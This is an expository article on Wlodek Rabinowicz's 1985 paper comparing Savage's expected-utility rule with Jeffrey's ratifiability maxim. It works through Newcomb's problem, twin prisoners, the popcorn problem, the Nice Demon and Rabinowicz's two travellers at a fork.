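# Rabinowicz's "Ratificationism without Ratification: Jeffrey Meets Savage"

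## Newcomb's problem and Jeffrey's ratifiability maxim

"Ratificationism without Ratification: Jeffrey Meets Savage" is a 1985 article by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, published in *Theory and Decision*. In it, Rabinowicz compares two rules from normative decision theory, the study of what makes a choice under uncertainty rational, and concludes that they do not always agree. The first rule comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It weighs each possible outcome of an act by how probable the agent now thinks the circumstances that would produce it. The second is a maxim from the 1983 edition of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, which tells agents to make only decisions they would still endorse once they had made them. Jeffrey devised the maxim to repair his earlier theory, which gave advice he had come to think wrong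 in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes. Savage's rule already gave the advice he wanted there.

*Om ratifikationismen* (Rabinowicz 1985) is a shorter Swedish version of the paper, published the same year. In it, Rabinowicz sided with Savage in the case where the two rules conflict, but admitted that he had no conclusive argument for either. In *Ratifiability and stability* (Rabinowicz 1988), he said that he had still given considerations like Jeffrey's some weight in 1985, but no longer did.

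### Two ways of weighing outcomes

In a decision problem, an agent chooses among acts without knowing which of several states the world is in. Each act combined with each state yields an outcome, which she values to some degree. In Savage's theory, the states are features of the world that she has no control over, and she is uncertain only about them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). The probabilities are subjective and measure how strongly she believes something just before she chooses.

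Write u(A, S) for the value of the outcome of act A in state S. The Savage value of an act weights each outcome by the plain, unconditional probability of the state:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey used the probability of the state given the act instead. This is the Jeffrey value:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A, so it is defined only if the agent gives A a positive probability. She must therefore have probabilities for her own acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that the standard framework in economics has no such probabilities.

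Jeffrey made the change because acts often influence states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to her and the effort of studying is worth −1. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies, 30% if she does not and, being undecided, 60% overall. If the unconditional 60% is used for both acts, studying has an expected utility of 5 and not studying has 6. With the conditional probabilities, studying has 8 and not studying has 3, so the calculation sensibly favors studying.

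Savage would reply that the student has picked the wrong states and should use ones that her studying cannot affect, such as how hard the exam is and how well she retains what she reads. The reply works, but she must first work out what depends on what before she can apply the theory, whereas Jeffrey's formula lets her use her original description of the problem without this step.

For this reason Rabinowicz compared Jeffrey's rule with a restricted version of Savage's, which tells you to maximise Savage value whenever you are sure that the states are causally independent of your acts. He thought that the Jeffrey of 1965 would have accepted this principle as a special case of his own rule. Jeffrey seemed at that time to assume that if an agent is sure her act cannot influence the state, then P(S | A) = P(S). Rabinowicz calls this the independence assumption. Given this assumption, the two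 formulas have the same weights and must yield the same advice.

### One box or two

Newcomb's problem violates the assumption. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this.

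| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent cares only about the money, thinks it as likely as not that the million is there, and believes the predictor to be right 90% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both. The probability of the million is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. The Jeffrey values are:

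V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The Savage values use 0.5 throughout:

U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Jeffrey's rule of 1965 therefore recommends taking one box, and Savage's rule recommends taking both. These recommendations depend little on the particular figures. Two-boxing has the higher Savage value by exactly $1,000, whatever the agent's probability for the million, because it pays $1,000 more in each column. One-boxing has the higher Jeffrey value once the predictor's success rate on each choice passes 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

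The agent is certain that taking a box cannot change what is in it, but the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.9, not 0.5. Rabinowicz shows that such a difference must arise with any predictor who is more likely than not to be right about each choice. The probability of the million given one-boxing and the probability of an empty box given two-boxing then both exceed one half, so they add up to more than one. The unconditional probabilities of those two states add up to exactly one, so at least one of the conditional probabilities must be higher than its unconditional counterpart.

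Rabinowicz calls a case Newcomb-like when the agent's act is evidence about a state that the act cannot influence. This can happen because the state influences the act or because the two have a common cause. In *Decision*, a later restatement of his views, Jeffrey takes an example of a common cause from the statistician R. A. Fisher. In the 1950s, Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene might incline its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If Fisher had been right, giving up cigarettes would have been evidence that one lacked the gene, but it would not have improved one's health.

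By 1983 several philosophers, including Jeffrey, had given up the independence assumption. Ellery Eells still defended it, arguing that the predictor's success must depend entirely on the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows these already has whatever evidence her act could supply.

### Evidence and influence

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two quantities that differ in Newcomb's problem: the news value of an act, or how glad the agent would be to learn that she was going to perform it, and its efficacy, or how much good she can expect it to bring about. Evidential decision theory, whose classic form is Jeffrey's 1965 rule, tells her to maximise news value. Causal decision theory tells her to maximise efficacy. Its versions differ in how they represent causal influence, but when the states are outside the agent's control, it recommends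 the act with the highest Savage value. In 1965 Jeffrey thought that news value and efficacy coincide. A sentence saying so remained in the 1983 edition, long after he had changed his mind, and Rabinowicz attributes this to an oversight.

The main argument for one-boxing is that people who do it get rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that every one-boxer gives up $1,000. Rabinowicz retells Brian Skyrms's version of the problem, in which Professor L takes only the opaque box, finds the million and exclaims that he is rich. His colleague Professor G remarks that he would have been $1,000 richer had he taken both. Both professors are right about the money, but they disagree about whether a rational choice is one that is associated with good results or one that does better than its alternatives would have done in the actual circumstances.

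According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, examples like Newcomb's led Jeffrey to agree with Professor G. that the choiceworthy act is not always the one with the highest Jeffrey value. He did not adopt Savage's formula, because it gives the right answer only if somebody first picks out states that the acts cannot influence, and he wanted a theory without causal notions. Ratifiability was his attempt to reach the causal theorist's answer using only conditional probabilities.

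### Deciding and doing

The maxim rests on a distinction between deciding to do something and doing it. Jeffrey observed that the decision is usually as good a sign of the state as the act that follows. If the predictor can foresee that Professor L will take one box, then L's decision to take one box already gives L all the evidence about what is inside that taking it would. So the agent should first suppose that she has reached a certain decision, and only then compare her acts. At that stage the evidence about the state is the same for every act, so she compares them only by the difference the acts themselves make.

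Let bA′ stand for the proposition that the agent's final decision is to do A′. The expected value of any act A on that supposition is

V(A | bA′) = Σ P(S | A & bA′) × u(A, S)

The formula differs from the 1965 one only in that the condition now includes the supposed decision as well as the act. It also assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on what she decided. A decision to do A′ is ratifiable if and only if V(A′ | bA′) is at least as high as V(A | bA′) for every alternative A, which means that A′ still looks best, or ties for best, once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's rule as "Make ratifiable decisions" and also in his more romantic wording, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Rabinowicz reads the maxim as a necessary and sufficient condition for acting correctly.

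To apply the definition, the agent has to ask how likely the million is if she decides to take one box and then takes both. That conditional probability has P(A & bA′) as its denominator. If she were certain to carry out her final decision, the denominator would be zero for every act other than A′, so the conditional probability would be undefined and the decision would be neither ratifiable nor unratifiable. Jeffrey therefore assumed that every final decision has some chance, however small, of not being carried out. In the passages Sobel quotes, his examples of what might intervene include death, a cerebral haemorrhage and a secret dose of sodium pentothal, a "truth drug" that might make a prisoner confess after he had decided not to. A change of mind does not count, because a decision the agent later revises was not her final one.

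Jeffrey assumes that a decision to perform one act may result in any of the other available acts. Rabinowicz considers this assumption indispensable to the theory but far from obvious. It is stronger than the claim that any decision may fail, which is easy to grant. Rabinowicz asks whether he could really make a final decision to stay at home this evening and then, without changing his mind, go to the cinema instead.

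### The maxim applied to the boxes

One more assumption turns the definition into numbers. Once the final decision is given, the act adds no further evidence about the state:

P(S | A & bA′) = P(S | bA′)

This is the screening-off assumption. Jeffrey conceded that it can fail and confined the maxim to cases where it holds, and Rabinowicz did the same. Under the assumption, the weights do not depend on the act, so the chance of a slip does not affect them and is needed only to keep the conditional probabilities defined.

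Let the decision be as good a sign as the act was before, so that the million has probability 0.9 if the agent decides on one box and 0.1 if she decides on both. (Strictly the figures for acts and decisions differ a little once slips are possible. With a slip rate of one in a million, and both decisions equally likely, the Jeffrey value of one-boxing moves by 80 cents.) The expected values are then:

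| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to take one | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Supposing a decision to take both | 100,000 | 101,000 |

One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent who supposes that she has decided on one box will think the million is very likely there and see that she would do better by taking the other box as well. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. If she supposes that she has decided on both boxes, she will think the million is probably absent and that switching to one box would only lose her the visible $1,000.

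Under the maxim, the agent compares figures only within each row, so she never compares the 900,000 for a one-boxer who carries out her decision with the 101,000 for a two-boxer who carries out hers. If she did, she would be back to using the rule of 1965 and would take one box. The maxim gives a convinced one-boxer no reason to change her mind, since her whole case was the difference between those two figures. It is an answer for people who already think that two-boxing is right and want an evidential theory that recommends it.

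### Why a dominant act always wins

Two-boxing is a dominant act, meaning one with a better outcome than any alternative in every state. The result for the boxes holds for dominant acts generally, as Rabinowicz notes, provided that screening-off holds and the agent is sure the states are beyond her influence. Take any supposed decision bA′ and any two acts A and B. Because both acts now have the same weights, one sum can be subtracted from the other state by state:

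V(A | bA′) − V(B | bA′) = Σ P(S | bA′) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)]

If A dominates B, every bracket is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the sum is positive too. A dominant act therefore beats its rivals on the supposition that the agent has decided on it, which makes it ratifiable. It also beats each rival on the supposition that she has decided on that rival, which makes all of them unratifiable. The same argument with P(S) as the weight shows that a dominant act always has the highest Savage value. The argument fails for the Jeffrey value because A has the weights P(S | A) and B has the weights P(S | B). This is why one-boxing could have the higher value in Jeffrey's 1965 theory even though it pays less in both columns.

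Jeffrey's favourite illustration was a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two prisoners in separate cells must each choose whether to confess. In Sobel's figures, each gets four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But each regards his own choice as strong evidence of his twin's, so under Jeffrey's 1965 rule he compares roughly four years for confessing with roughly one for silence, and stays silent. Under the ratifiability maxim, he first supposes that he has decided to confess. His twin has then almost certainly confessed too, so confessing would mean four years and silence ten. If he supposes instead that he has decided to stay silent, his twin is almost certainly silent too, so confessing would mean going free and silence would mean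 a year. Only confessing is ratifiable, which is the result Jeffrey wanted from the theory.

The proof depends on both examples having a dominant act. When no act is best in every state, some brackets are positive and others negative, so the sign of the sum depends on the weights. Savage uses the agent's probabilities before she chooses, P(S), as weights, while Jeffrey uses the probabilities she would have after deciding, P(S | bA′). These differ in a Newcomb-like case, and Rabinowicz built his example of two travellers at a fork so that a different act is best under each set of weights.

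## Two cases where a decision does not settle the evidence

Jeffrey's maxim weights outcomes by P(S | A & bA′), the probability of a state given both an act and a supposed final decision. Rabinowicz shows that this can often be simplified. Adding A to the condition could change the probability of S for two reasons: doing A might help to bring S about, or it might be evidence about S that the decision had not already supplied. An agent who is sure that her acts cannot influence the states can set aside the first reason, and the screening-off assumption removes the second. So A can be dropped from the condition, which leaves

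V(A | bA′) = Σ P(S | bA′) × u(A, S)

This is Savage's formula with the probabilities the agent would have after deciding in place of her present ones.

Rabinowicz recognizes an obvious objection to screening-off: an agent may regard her decision as a slightly poorer sign of the state than the act itself. He still assumes screening-off, so his argument against the maxim does not depend on its failure. Two other cases show what happens when screening-off fails.

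### Twins who slip together

If screening-off holds, confessing is the only ratifiable act in Jeffrey's prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant to Jeffrey in which anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way.

Suppose that a prisoner has decided to confess. His twin has almost certainly decided to confess too. If the prisoner nevertheless stays silent, something must have interfered, and it has almost certainly interfered with his twin as well. His silence is therefore a sign that his twin is silent, even though he had decided to confess. The same reasoning applies to a slip in the other direction. Counting each year in prison as −1 and rounding off near-certainties, Sobel gets these values:

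| | Value of confessing | Value of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to confess | −4 | −1 |
| Supposing a decision to stay silent | −4 | −1 |

Silence is now the only ratifiable act, although confessing still gives each prisoner a better outcome whatever the other does. The maxim therefore leads to the same choice as Jeffrey's 1965 rule, which it was supposed to correct.

It does not help that slips are rare. If only one decision in a million goes astray, but the twin almost always slips when the prisoner does, then the twin's silence is still almost certain given that the prisoner has slipped into silence. Nor do the slips have to go together so reliably. On the supposition of a decision to confess, let r be the probability that the twin is silent if the prisoner is. Staying silent costs him one year if the twin is silent and ten if the twin confesses, so it is worth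 9r − 10, against about −4 for confessing. Confessing therefore stops being ratifiable once r exceeds two thirds. Silence becomes ratifiable even sooner, once a slip into confessing gives at least a one-in-four chance that the twin has confessed too. (These thresholds follow from Sobel's figures, though he does not work them out.)

Jeffrey accepted the counterexample. He still trusted the maxim in a 1981 paper, but in the preface to the 1983 edition he wrote that it gives the right solution in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel suspects that Jeffrey added the bracketed words at the last minute.

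Jeffrey also thought the variant more plausible than the original, but Sobel doubts this. A change of mind does not count as a slip, and it is hard to see why a prisoner would expect a haemorrhage or a truth drug to affect him if and only if it affected his twin. Sobel still thinks the variant refutes the maxim, because the case is possible, but he also wanted a counterexample that nobody could call far-fetched.

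### The popcorn problem

In Sobel's own example, a woman in a cinema would love some popcorn, but she is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so she has decided not to go and look. She also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN!!! flashes on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. She thinks she is very suggestible and is nearly sure that she will end up going if and only if this signal influences her. Her going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, although it would have no effect on whether there is any.

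Sobel describes the outcomes only in words. The numbers in brackets are one way of filling them in:

| | Popcorn available | Sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good (10) | very bad (−10) |
| Stay | bad (−5) | so-so (0) |

Neither act is dominant, because going is better if there is popcorn and staying is better if there is none. Suppose she gives popcorn a probability of 2% overall, 95% if she goes, and 0.1% if she stays. Going then has a Savage value of −9.6 and staying has −0.1, so she should stay under Savage's rule. The Jeffrey values are 9 for going and about 0 for staying, so she should go under Jeffrey's 1965 rule.

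To apply the maxim, she has to consider what she would learn from a slip. Suppose first that her final decision is to go. She expects to decide this only under the influence of the signal, so popcorn is now very likely. If she then failed to go, the cause would be something like a stroke, which has nothing to do with popcorn. The probability of popcorn would therefore stay the same, so screening-off holds in this case.

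Now suppose that her final decision is to stay. If she found herself going anyway, the natural explanation would be that the signal was making her do it. Sobel thinks that she could go intentionally, knowing what she was doing, without having decided to. Going would then still be strong evidence of popcorn, so screening-off fails. With the same illustrative numbers, the values are:

| | Value of going | Value of staying |
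|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to go | 9 | −4.75 |
| Supposing a decision to stay | 9 | about 0 |

Going is ratifiable and staying is not. The maxim therefore sends her out for popcorn that she is nearly certain does not exist.

Jeffrey restricts the maxim to cases with screening-off, which excludes both this example and van Fraassen's. The restriction prevents bad advice in these cases only by making the maxim inapplicable to them. It also means that an agent cannot use the maxim until she has a view about what might make her fail to carry out her decision, and about what such a failure would indicate. People seldom have reason to think about this in ordinary decisions.

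### A definition without decisions

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, spells out Jeffrey's idea in a different way, using only acts and states. Skyrms later adopted an equivalent definition. For any two acts A and B, let

U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B, S)

U(B | A) is the Savage value that B would have if the agent learned that she was going to do A. An act A is stable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Skyrms and Harper call such an act ratifiable. Harper acknowledges that Jeffrey defines ratifiability differently, but thinks that this definition is better. The name "stable" comes from Rabinowicz's 1988 paper. His *Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989) defines a stable option as one that maximises expected utility on the assumption that the agent is going to choose it.

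Skyrms points out a simple connection with Jeffrey's theory of 1965. If B is replaced by A in the formula, the result is

U(A | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S) = V(A)

So the test for whether A is stable scores A at its Jeffrey value. It scores each rival B at U(B | A), which uses the probabilities given A, rather than at B's Jeffrey value V(B), which uses the probabilities given B.

One of Harper's games shows the difference. You choose between A1 and A2 while an opponent independently chooses between B1 and B2. Your payoffs are:

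| | Opponent plays B1 | Opponent plays B2 |
|---|---|---|
| You play A1 | 3 | 0 |
| You play A2 | 10 | 2 |

The opponent's best reply to A1 is B1, and his best reply to A2 is B2. You are certain that he will choose the best reply to whatever you do. The Jeffrey values are therefore 3 for A1 and 2 for A2, so evidential decision theory recommends A1. But A1 is unstable, because if you suppose that you will play it, you expect B1, and A2 would then yield 10. A2 is stable, because it yields 2 against B2, while A1 would yield 0.

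An evidential theorist might object that the 10 is irrelevant because you are certain you will never receive it. Harper replies that the rules of the game make the opponent's choice independent of yours. An opponent who is playing B1 would still play it if you switched to A2.

With stability, we also need not ask how a final decision might fail. The definition requires each act to have some positive probability, but not that an agent who has decided on one act might perform another. So it no longer matters whether Rabinowicz could decide to stay at home and then go to the cinema without changing his mind.

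Neither Harper nor Skyrms applies the definition to van Fraassen's twins or to the popcorn problem, but the results are easy to derive. For the twins, the values are the same as those the maxim gave in the original dilemma, so confessing is stable and silence is not. Whether the twins would slip together makes no difference, because the calculation does not include what happens after a slip. Stability therefore gives the answer Jeffrey wanted in both the original and the variant.

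In the popcorn problem, both acts are stable. If the woman supposes that she will go, she expects popcorn, and going is worth 9 against −4.75 for staying. If she supposes that she will stay, she expects none, and staying is worth about 0 against about −10 for going. The new definition corrects the mistake of ruling out staying, but it does not rule out going, so something else has to decide between them. Harper's rule is to take the stable act with the highest unconditional causal utility, which here is the Savage value, so he would tell her to stay. But her low probability for popcorn before choosing then settles the matter, just as it does for Savage.

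### The causal judgement behind the states

As Sobel notes, Jeffrey introduced decisions as a basic notion, distinct from acts and prior to them, to keep causal notions out of his maxim. The definition of stability does not require separate decisions, but someone must choose the states, and that choice depends on causal knowledge.

For example, suppose the student deciding whether to study for her exam mistakenly treats passing and failing as the states. If she supposes that she will study, her chance of passing is 90% and studying is worth 8, as before. Not studying is worth 9, because the formula keeps her chance of passing at 90% while she avoids the effort of studying. Studying is therefore unstable. If she supposes that she will not study, not studying is worth 3 and studying is worth 2, so not studying is stable. To avoid the absurd advice not to study, she has to choose her states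 as Savage would.

Jeffrey's own formula avoids this mistake because it includes the act in the condition. When she supposes that she has decided to study but then does not, her chance of passing drops to 30% and not studying is worth 3. This assumes that her act affects the result and her decision alone does not. Studying is still worth 8, so it is ratifiable.

But including the act also causes the trouble with the twins and the popcorn. The conditional probability changes both when the act influences the state and when it is only a sign of the state, and the formula does not distinguish the two. Jeffrey's restriction does not remove the difficulty. In the student's case, as in the other two, P(S | A & bA′) differs from P(S | bA′). If Jeffrey excludes every case in which they differ, he loses the student's case, where his maxim gives good advice. If he wants to exclude only the cases in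 which the difference is merely evidential, he needs causal knowledge to identify them, which he was trying to do without.

Skyrms draws a similar conclusion about the formal definition. Savage's framework does not contain the probabilities of states given acts, and Jeffrey's does not distinguish states from other propositions, so the definition needs something from both. Skyrms argues that the agent must make two causal judgements. She must first identify the acts, which are propositions she can make true if she pleases, and then identify states outside her influence. After that, she can find the right act more simply by maximising Savage value. Skyrms therefore thinks ratifiability is important for the questions it raises about deliberation, self-knowledge and equilibrium in games, rather than as a repair to Jeffrey's theory.

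In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) defines ratifiability in explicitly causal terms. His states are "dependency hypotheses", each of which completely specifies how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. An act is "causally ratifiable" if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that she has irrevocably chosen it. Like Jeffrey, Joyce asks the agent to suppose she has made a choice, but he compares the acts by what they would cause.

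In *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, Shin (1991) formalises Jeffrey's notion and shows that a theory of counterfactual beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be the case if something were different, yields the same structure more directly. It follows that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide, provided that they are formalised suitably and the agent's beliefs satisfy certain restrictions. Under these conditions, ratifiability looks closer to causal decision theory than Jeffrey's vocabulary suggests.

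Jeffrey defines his maxim entirely in terms of conditional probabilities, so the definition does not presuppose causal decision theory. But an agent who uses the maxim without causal information cannot tell when it will give the causal theorist's answer and when it will go wrong, as it does with van Fraassen's twins.

### The Nice Demon

A defender of Jeffrey would be partly right to say that the two theories agree by the time the agent acts, even if they disagree when she starts to deliberate. If she chooses A and updates on having chosen it, her probability for each state changes from P(S) to P(S | A), so the Savage value of each act B becomes what U(B | A) was before. A stable act therefore has the highest Savage value once she has chosen it. Skyrms proves that this holds even if the probabilities of the states given the acts shift during deliberation, as long as they shift continuously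 and the act remains stable throughout some period just before the choice.

This result concerns Savage values. Skyrms uses another example, the Nice Demon, to show that Jeffrey values need not converge on them. A demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose, and has arranged for her to get a reward if he is right. She is certain that he is. Her payoffs and initial probabilities are:

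| | State 1 (demon predicted Act 1) | State 2 (demon predicted Act 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | pays 1, probability 0.9 | pays 0, probability 0 |
| Act 2 | pays 0, probability 0 | pays 2, probability 0.1 |

The Savage values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for Act 2. The Jeffrey values are 1 and 2, because each act makes the corresponding state certain. Both acts are stable, but Act 1 has the higher Savage value and Act 2 has the higher Jeffrey value.

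Deliberation cannot remove the disagreement unless the agent comes to think that the demon might be wrong, and Skyrms argues that she cannot do this coherently. At the start she would give away a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, because she thinks it is worthless. If she later gave the demon's being wrong a probability above zero, she would be willing to buy the bet back, and would lose money whatever happened. The zero probabilities must therefore stay at zero, and the Jeffrey values remain at 1 and 2. If she settles on Act 1, the Savage values end up at 1 and 0, and the two theories still favour different acts. If she settles on Act 2, the Savage values end up at 0 and 2. Both theories then favour Act 2, though they still assign different values to Act 1.

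Skyrms does not consider this decisive. A defender could say that a suitably rational agent would never start with such probabilities. The proof also requires the agent to be certain that the demon is right, because if the demon had a 1% chance of error, the table would contain no zeros.

The Nice Demon example is a harder case for Jeffrey than Newcomb's problem if the agent knows herself well. Skyrms shows that an agent who knows that she will maximise Savage value after taking in her evidence, and knows how she would break any ties, must already be certain that she will choose a stable act. In Newcomb's problem, the only stable act is taking both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero and no defined Jeffrey value, so the two formulas cannot conflict. In the Nice Demon example, such self-knowledge does not rule out either act.

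Ellery Eells argued that as an agent repeatedly recalculates her Jeffrey values in light of her own inclinations, her acts eventually stop being evidence about states they cannot influence. Sobel replies that even if this is true, it does not help in the popcorn problem. The woman's first calculation favours going, so she comes to think she will probably go, and this makes popcorn seem more likely. Further calculations strengthen the effect. By the end she may regard popcorn as nearly certain whether she goes or stays, and Savage's formula, using her new probabilities, would also recommend going. The two theories then agree on going, even though all her evidence about the vendor had pointed to staying.

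Huttegger gives a more favourable result for Newcomb's problem. In his model, an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule becomes certain that she will take both boxes if deliberation keeps weakening the correlation between her acts and the contents of the box until it disappears. He accepts that this may not happen if she believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects her choice. The woman in the cinema believes this about the signal. But Sobel notes that the same probabilities could have a different source, such as a manager who predicts customers' choices well and stocks popcorn accordingly.

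Sobel thinks philosophers were misled by concentrating on problems like Newcomb's, in which the right act is also dominant. He suggests that if they had looked earlier at problems without a dominant act, probably no one would have proposed the ratifiability maxim.

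## Two travellers at a fork: where Jeffrey and Savage conflict

Jeffrey confines his maxim to cases where screening-off holds, so he can set aside van Fraassen's twins and the popcorn problem, but not Rabinowicz's own example, which assumes screening-off. That example also has no dominant act and exactly one ratifiable act.

In Rabinowicz's example, two travellers, X and Y, have set out from different places to meet. Each has come to a fork where he can go left, straight on or right. They will meet only if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road is slightly shorter but has a high toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. The travellers have no telephone or radio, and neither has time to wait for the other. Neither may toss a coin, perhaps because their religion forbids leaving important choices to chance.

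X values the outcomes as follows, and Y's values are analogous:

| | Y goes left | Y goes straight | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers follow a simple pattern. Meeting is worth 1, the comfort of the left road adds 0.1, and the toll takes away 0.5.

X and Y are psychological twins and know it. They have faced similar problems several times before and have nearly always done the same thing. Usually both went left, because that road has no toll and guarantees at least 0.1, while the other two can yield 0 or −0.5. Because of this caution, they have usually missed each other. They should have agreed long ago that one would go left and the other right and that they would share the cost of the rougher road, and Rabinowicz admits that it was stupid of them not to.

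X concludes from this history that Y will go left with a probability above 0.5, and that whichever way X finally decides to go, Y will go the same way with a probability above 0.8. X is certain that his choice has no influence on Y's, so the case is Newcomb-like.

### Right or straight on

Rabinowicz gives only these lower bounds, so the exact probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose X thinks he will decide to go left with probability 0.8, straight with 0.1 and right with 0.1. He thinks Y will match his decision with probability 0.85, and will otherwise be equally likely to take either of the other roads. The probability that Y goes left is then

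P(Y left) = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.695

Y's going straight and Y's going right have a probability of 0.1525 each. Because meeting is always worth 1, the Savage values are easy to calculate:

U(left) = 0.1 + P(Y right) = 0.2525

U(straight) = P(Y straight) − 0.5 = −0.3475

U(right) = P(Y left) = 0.695

Savage's rule tells X to go right, since Y is probably going left. To apply the maxim, X has to suppose each decision in turn:

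| | Value of left | Value of straight | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to go left | 0.175 | −0.425 | 0.85 |
| Supposing a decision to go straight | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| Supposing a decision to go right | 0.95 | −0.425 | 0.075 |

If X supposes that he has decided to go left, he expects Y to go left too, so going right looks better. If he supposes that he has decided to go right, going left looks better. A decision to take either side road is evidence that it is the wrong one, because the travellers can meet by the side roads only if they do different things. They can meet on the straight road by doing the same thing, so going straight is the only ratifiable option.

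Rabinowicz's bound of 0.8 is just high enough to guarantee that straight is ratifiable, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two roads. His bound of 0.5 for Y's going left is slightly too low, because right has a higher Savage value than left only if the probability that Y goes left exceeds the probability that Y goes right by more than 0.1. If these probabilities were 0.51 and 0.45, left would be worth 0.55 and right only 0.51. Any probability above 0.55 that Y goes left is enough, and the rest of Rabinowicz's argument is unaffected.

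Apart from the small effect of slips, the Jeffrey values are the figures for decisions that X carries out, namely 0.175 for left, 0.35 for straight and 0.075 for right. X therefore also goes straight under Jeffrey's 1965 rule. Jeffrey introduced the maxim to correct that rule, but at the fork both give the same answer, which conflicts with Savage's. Harper's rule of taking the stable act with the highest Savage value does not remove the conflict, because straight is the only stable act.

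### Probabilities before and after the choice

According to Rabinowicz, the conflict arises because Savage's rule uses the probabilities X assigns to Y's direction before choosing, while the maxim uses those X assigns after choosing. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the better act with either set of probabilities, but at the fork the better act depends on which set is used.

The before-choice probabilities are an average of the after-choice ones, weighted by how likely X thinks he is to make each decision. So X expects Y to go left mainly because he expects to go left himself. If he had given himself an 80% chance of going right, the probability of Y going right would have been 0.695. The Savage value of left would then have been 0.795 against 0.1525 for right, and Savage's rule would have recommended going left. The maxim would still have recommended going straight, because it does not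 depend on his predictions about his own decision.

This is an attractive feature of the maxim, since it seems odd that what X ought to do should depend on what he expects to do. A causal decision theory can have this feature too. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow (2020) proposes one whose advice does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. The theory considers what an act indicates about whether that act would make things worse, but ignores what it indicates about how good things already were.

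### If both travellers follow Savage

Rabinowicz defends Savage's advice against two objections that a follower of Jeffrey might raise. One is that X and Y are in exactly the same position, so if both follow Savage's rule, they go right, miss each other and get 0 each. If both followed the maxim, they would go straight, pay the toll and meet, for 0.5 each. Everyone would do better by following the maxim, which seems to count against Savage's rule.

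Rabinowicz replies that the maxim has the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where it requires both prisoners to confess although both would be better off if they both stayed silent. Jeffrey knew this and did not consider it a defect, so he could not consistently use the objection against Savage.

A defender of the 1965 rule could point out that it keeps Jeffrey's twin prisoners silent, but Rabinowicz has another example that causes trouble for this rule too. Two agents with identical interests each choose among three acts. They get 10 each if both choose the first or both choose the third, 9 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's. The second act stands out because the other two have the same payoff, so each agent may think the other is most likely to choose it. If they think it sufficiently more likely than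 the other two, Savage's rule and the maxim both recommend it. So does the 1965 rule, because with no such evidence its weights are the same as Savage's. Agents who choose separately by any of the three rules can thus get 9 each when together they could have had 10 each.

### Justified but false

Rabinowicz thinks Jeffrey would take the other objection more seriously. If X decided to go right, he would then be fairly sure, and fully justified in thinking, that Y was going right too, so he would expect his decision to make him miss the meeting. The objector suggests that X should guard against this by choosing on the basis of his after-choice probabilities.

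Rabinowicz answers on Savage's behalf that X now believes Y will go left and is sure that his choice cannot change what Y does. X therefore thinks the belief he would have after deciding to go right would be justified but false, and he has no reason to be guided by it.

X now gives a probability of only 0.1525 to Y's going right. But he also thinks that if he himself decides to go right, Y will go right with probability 0.85. So he now expects that if he ever comes to hold the later belief, it will probably be true. The two figures are compatible because he thinks he is unlikely to decide to go right.

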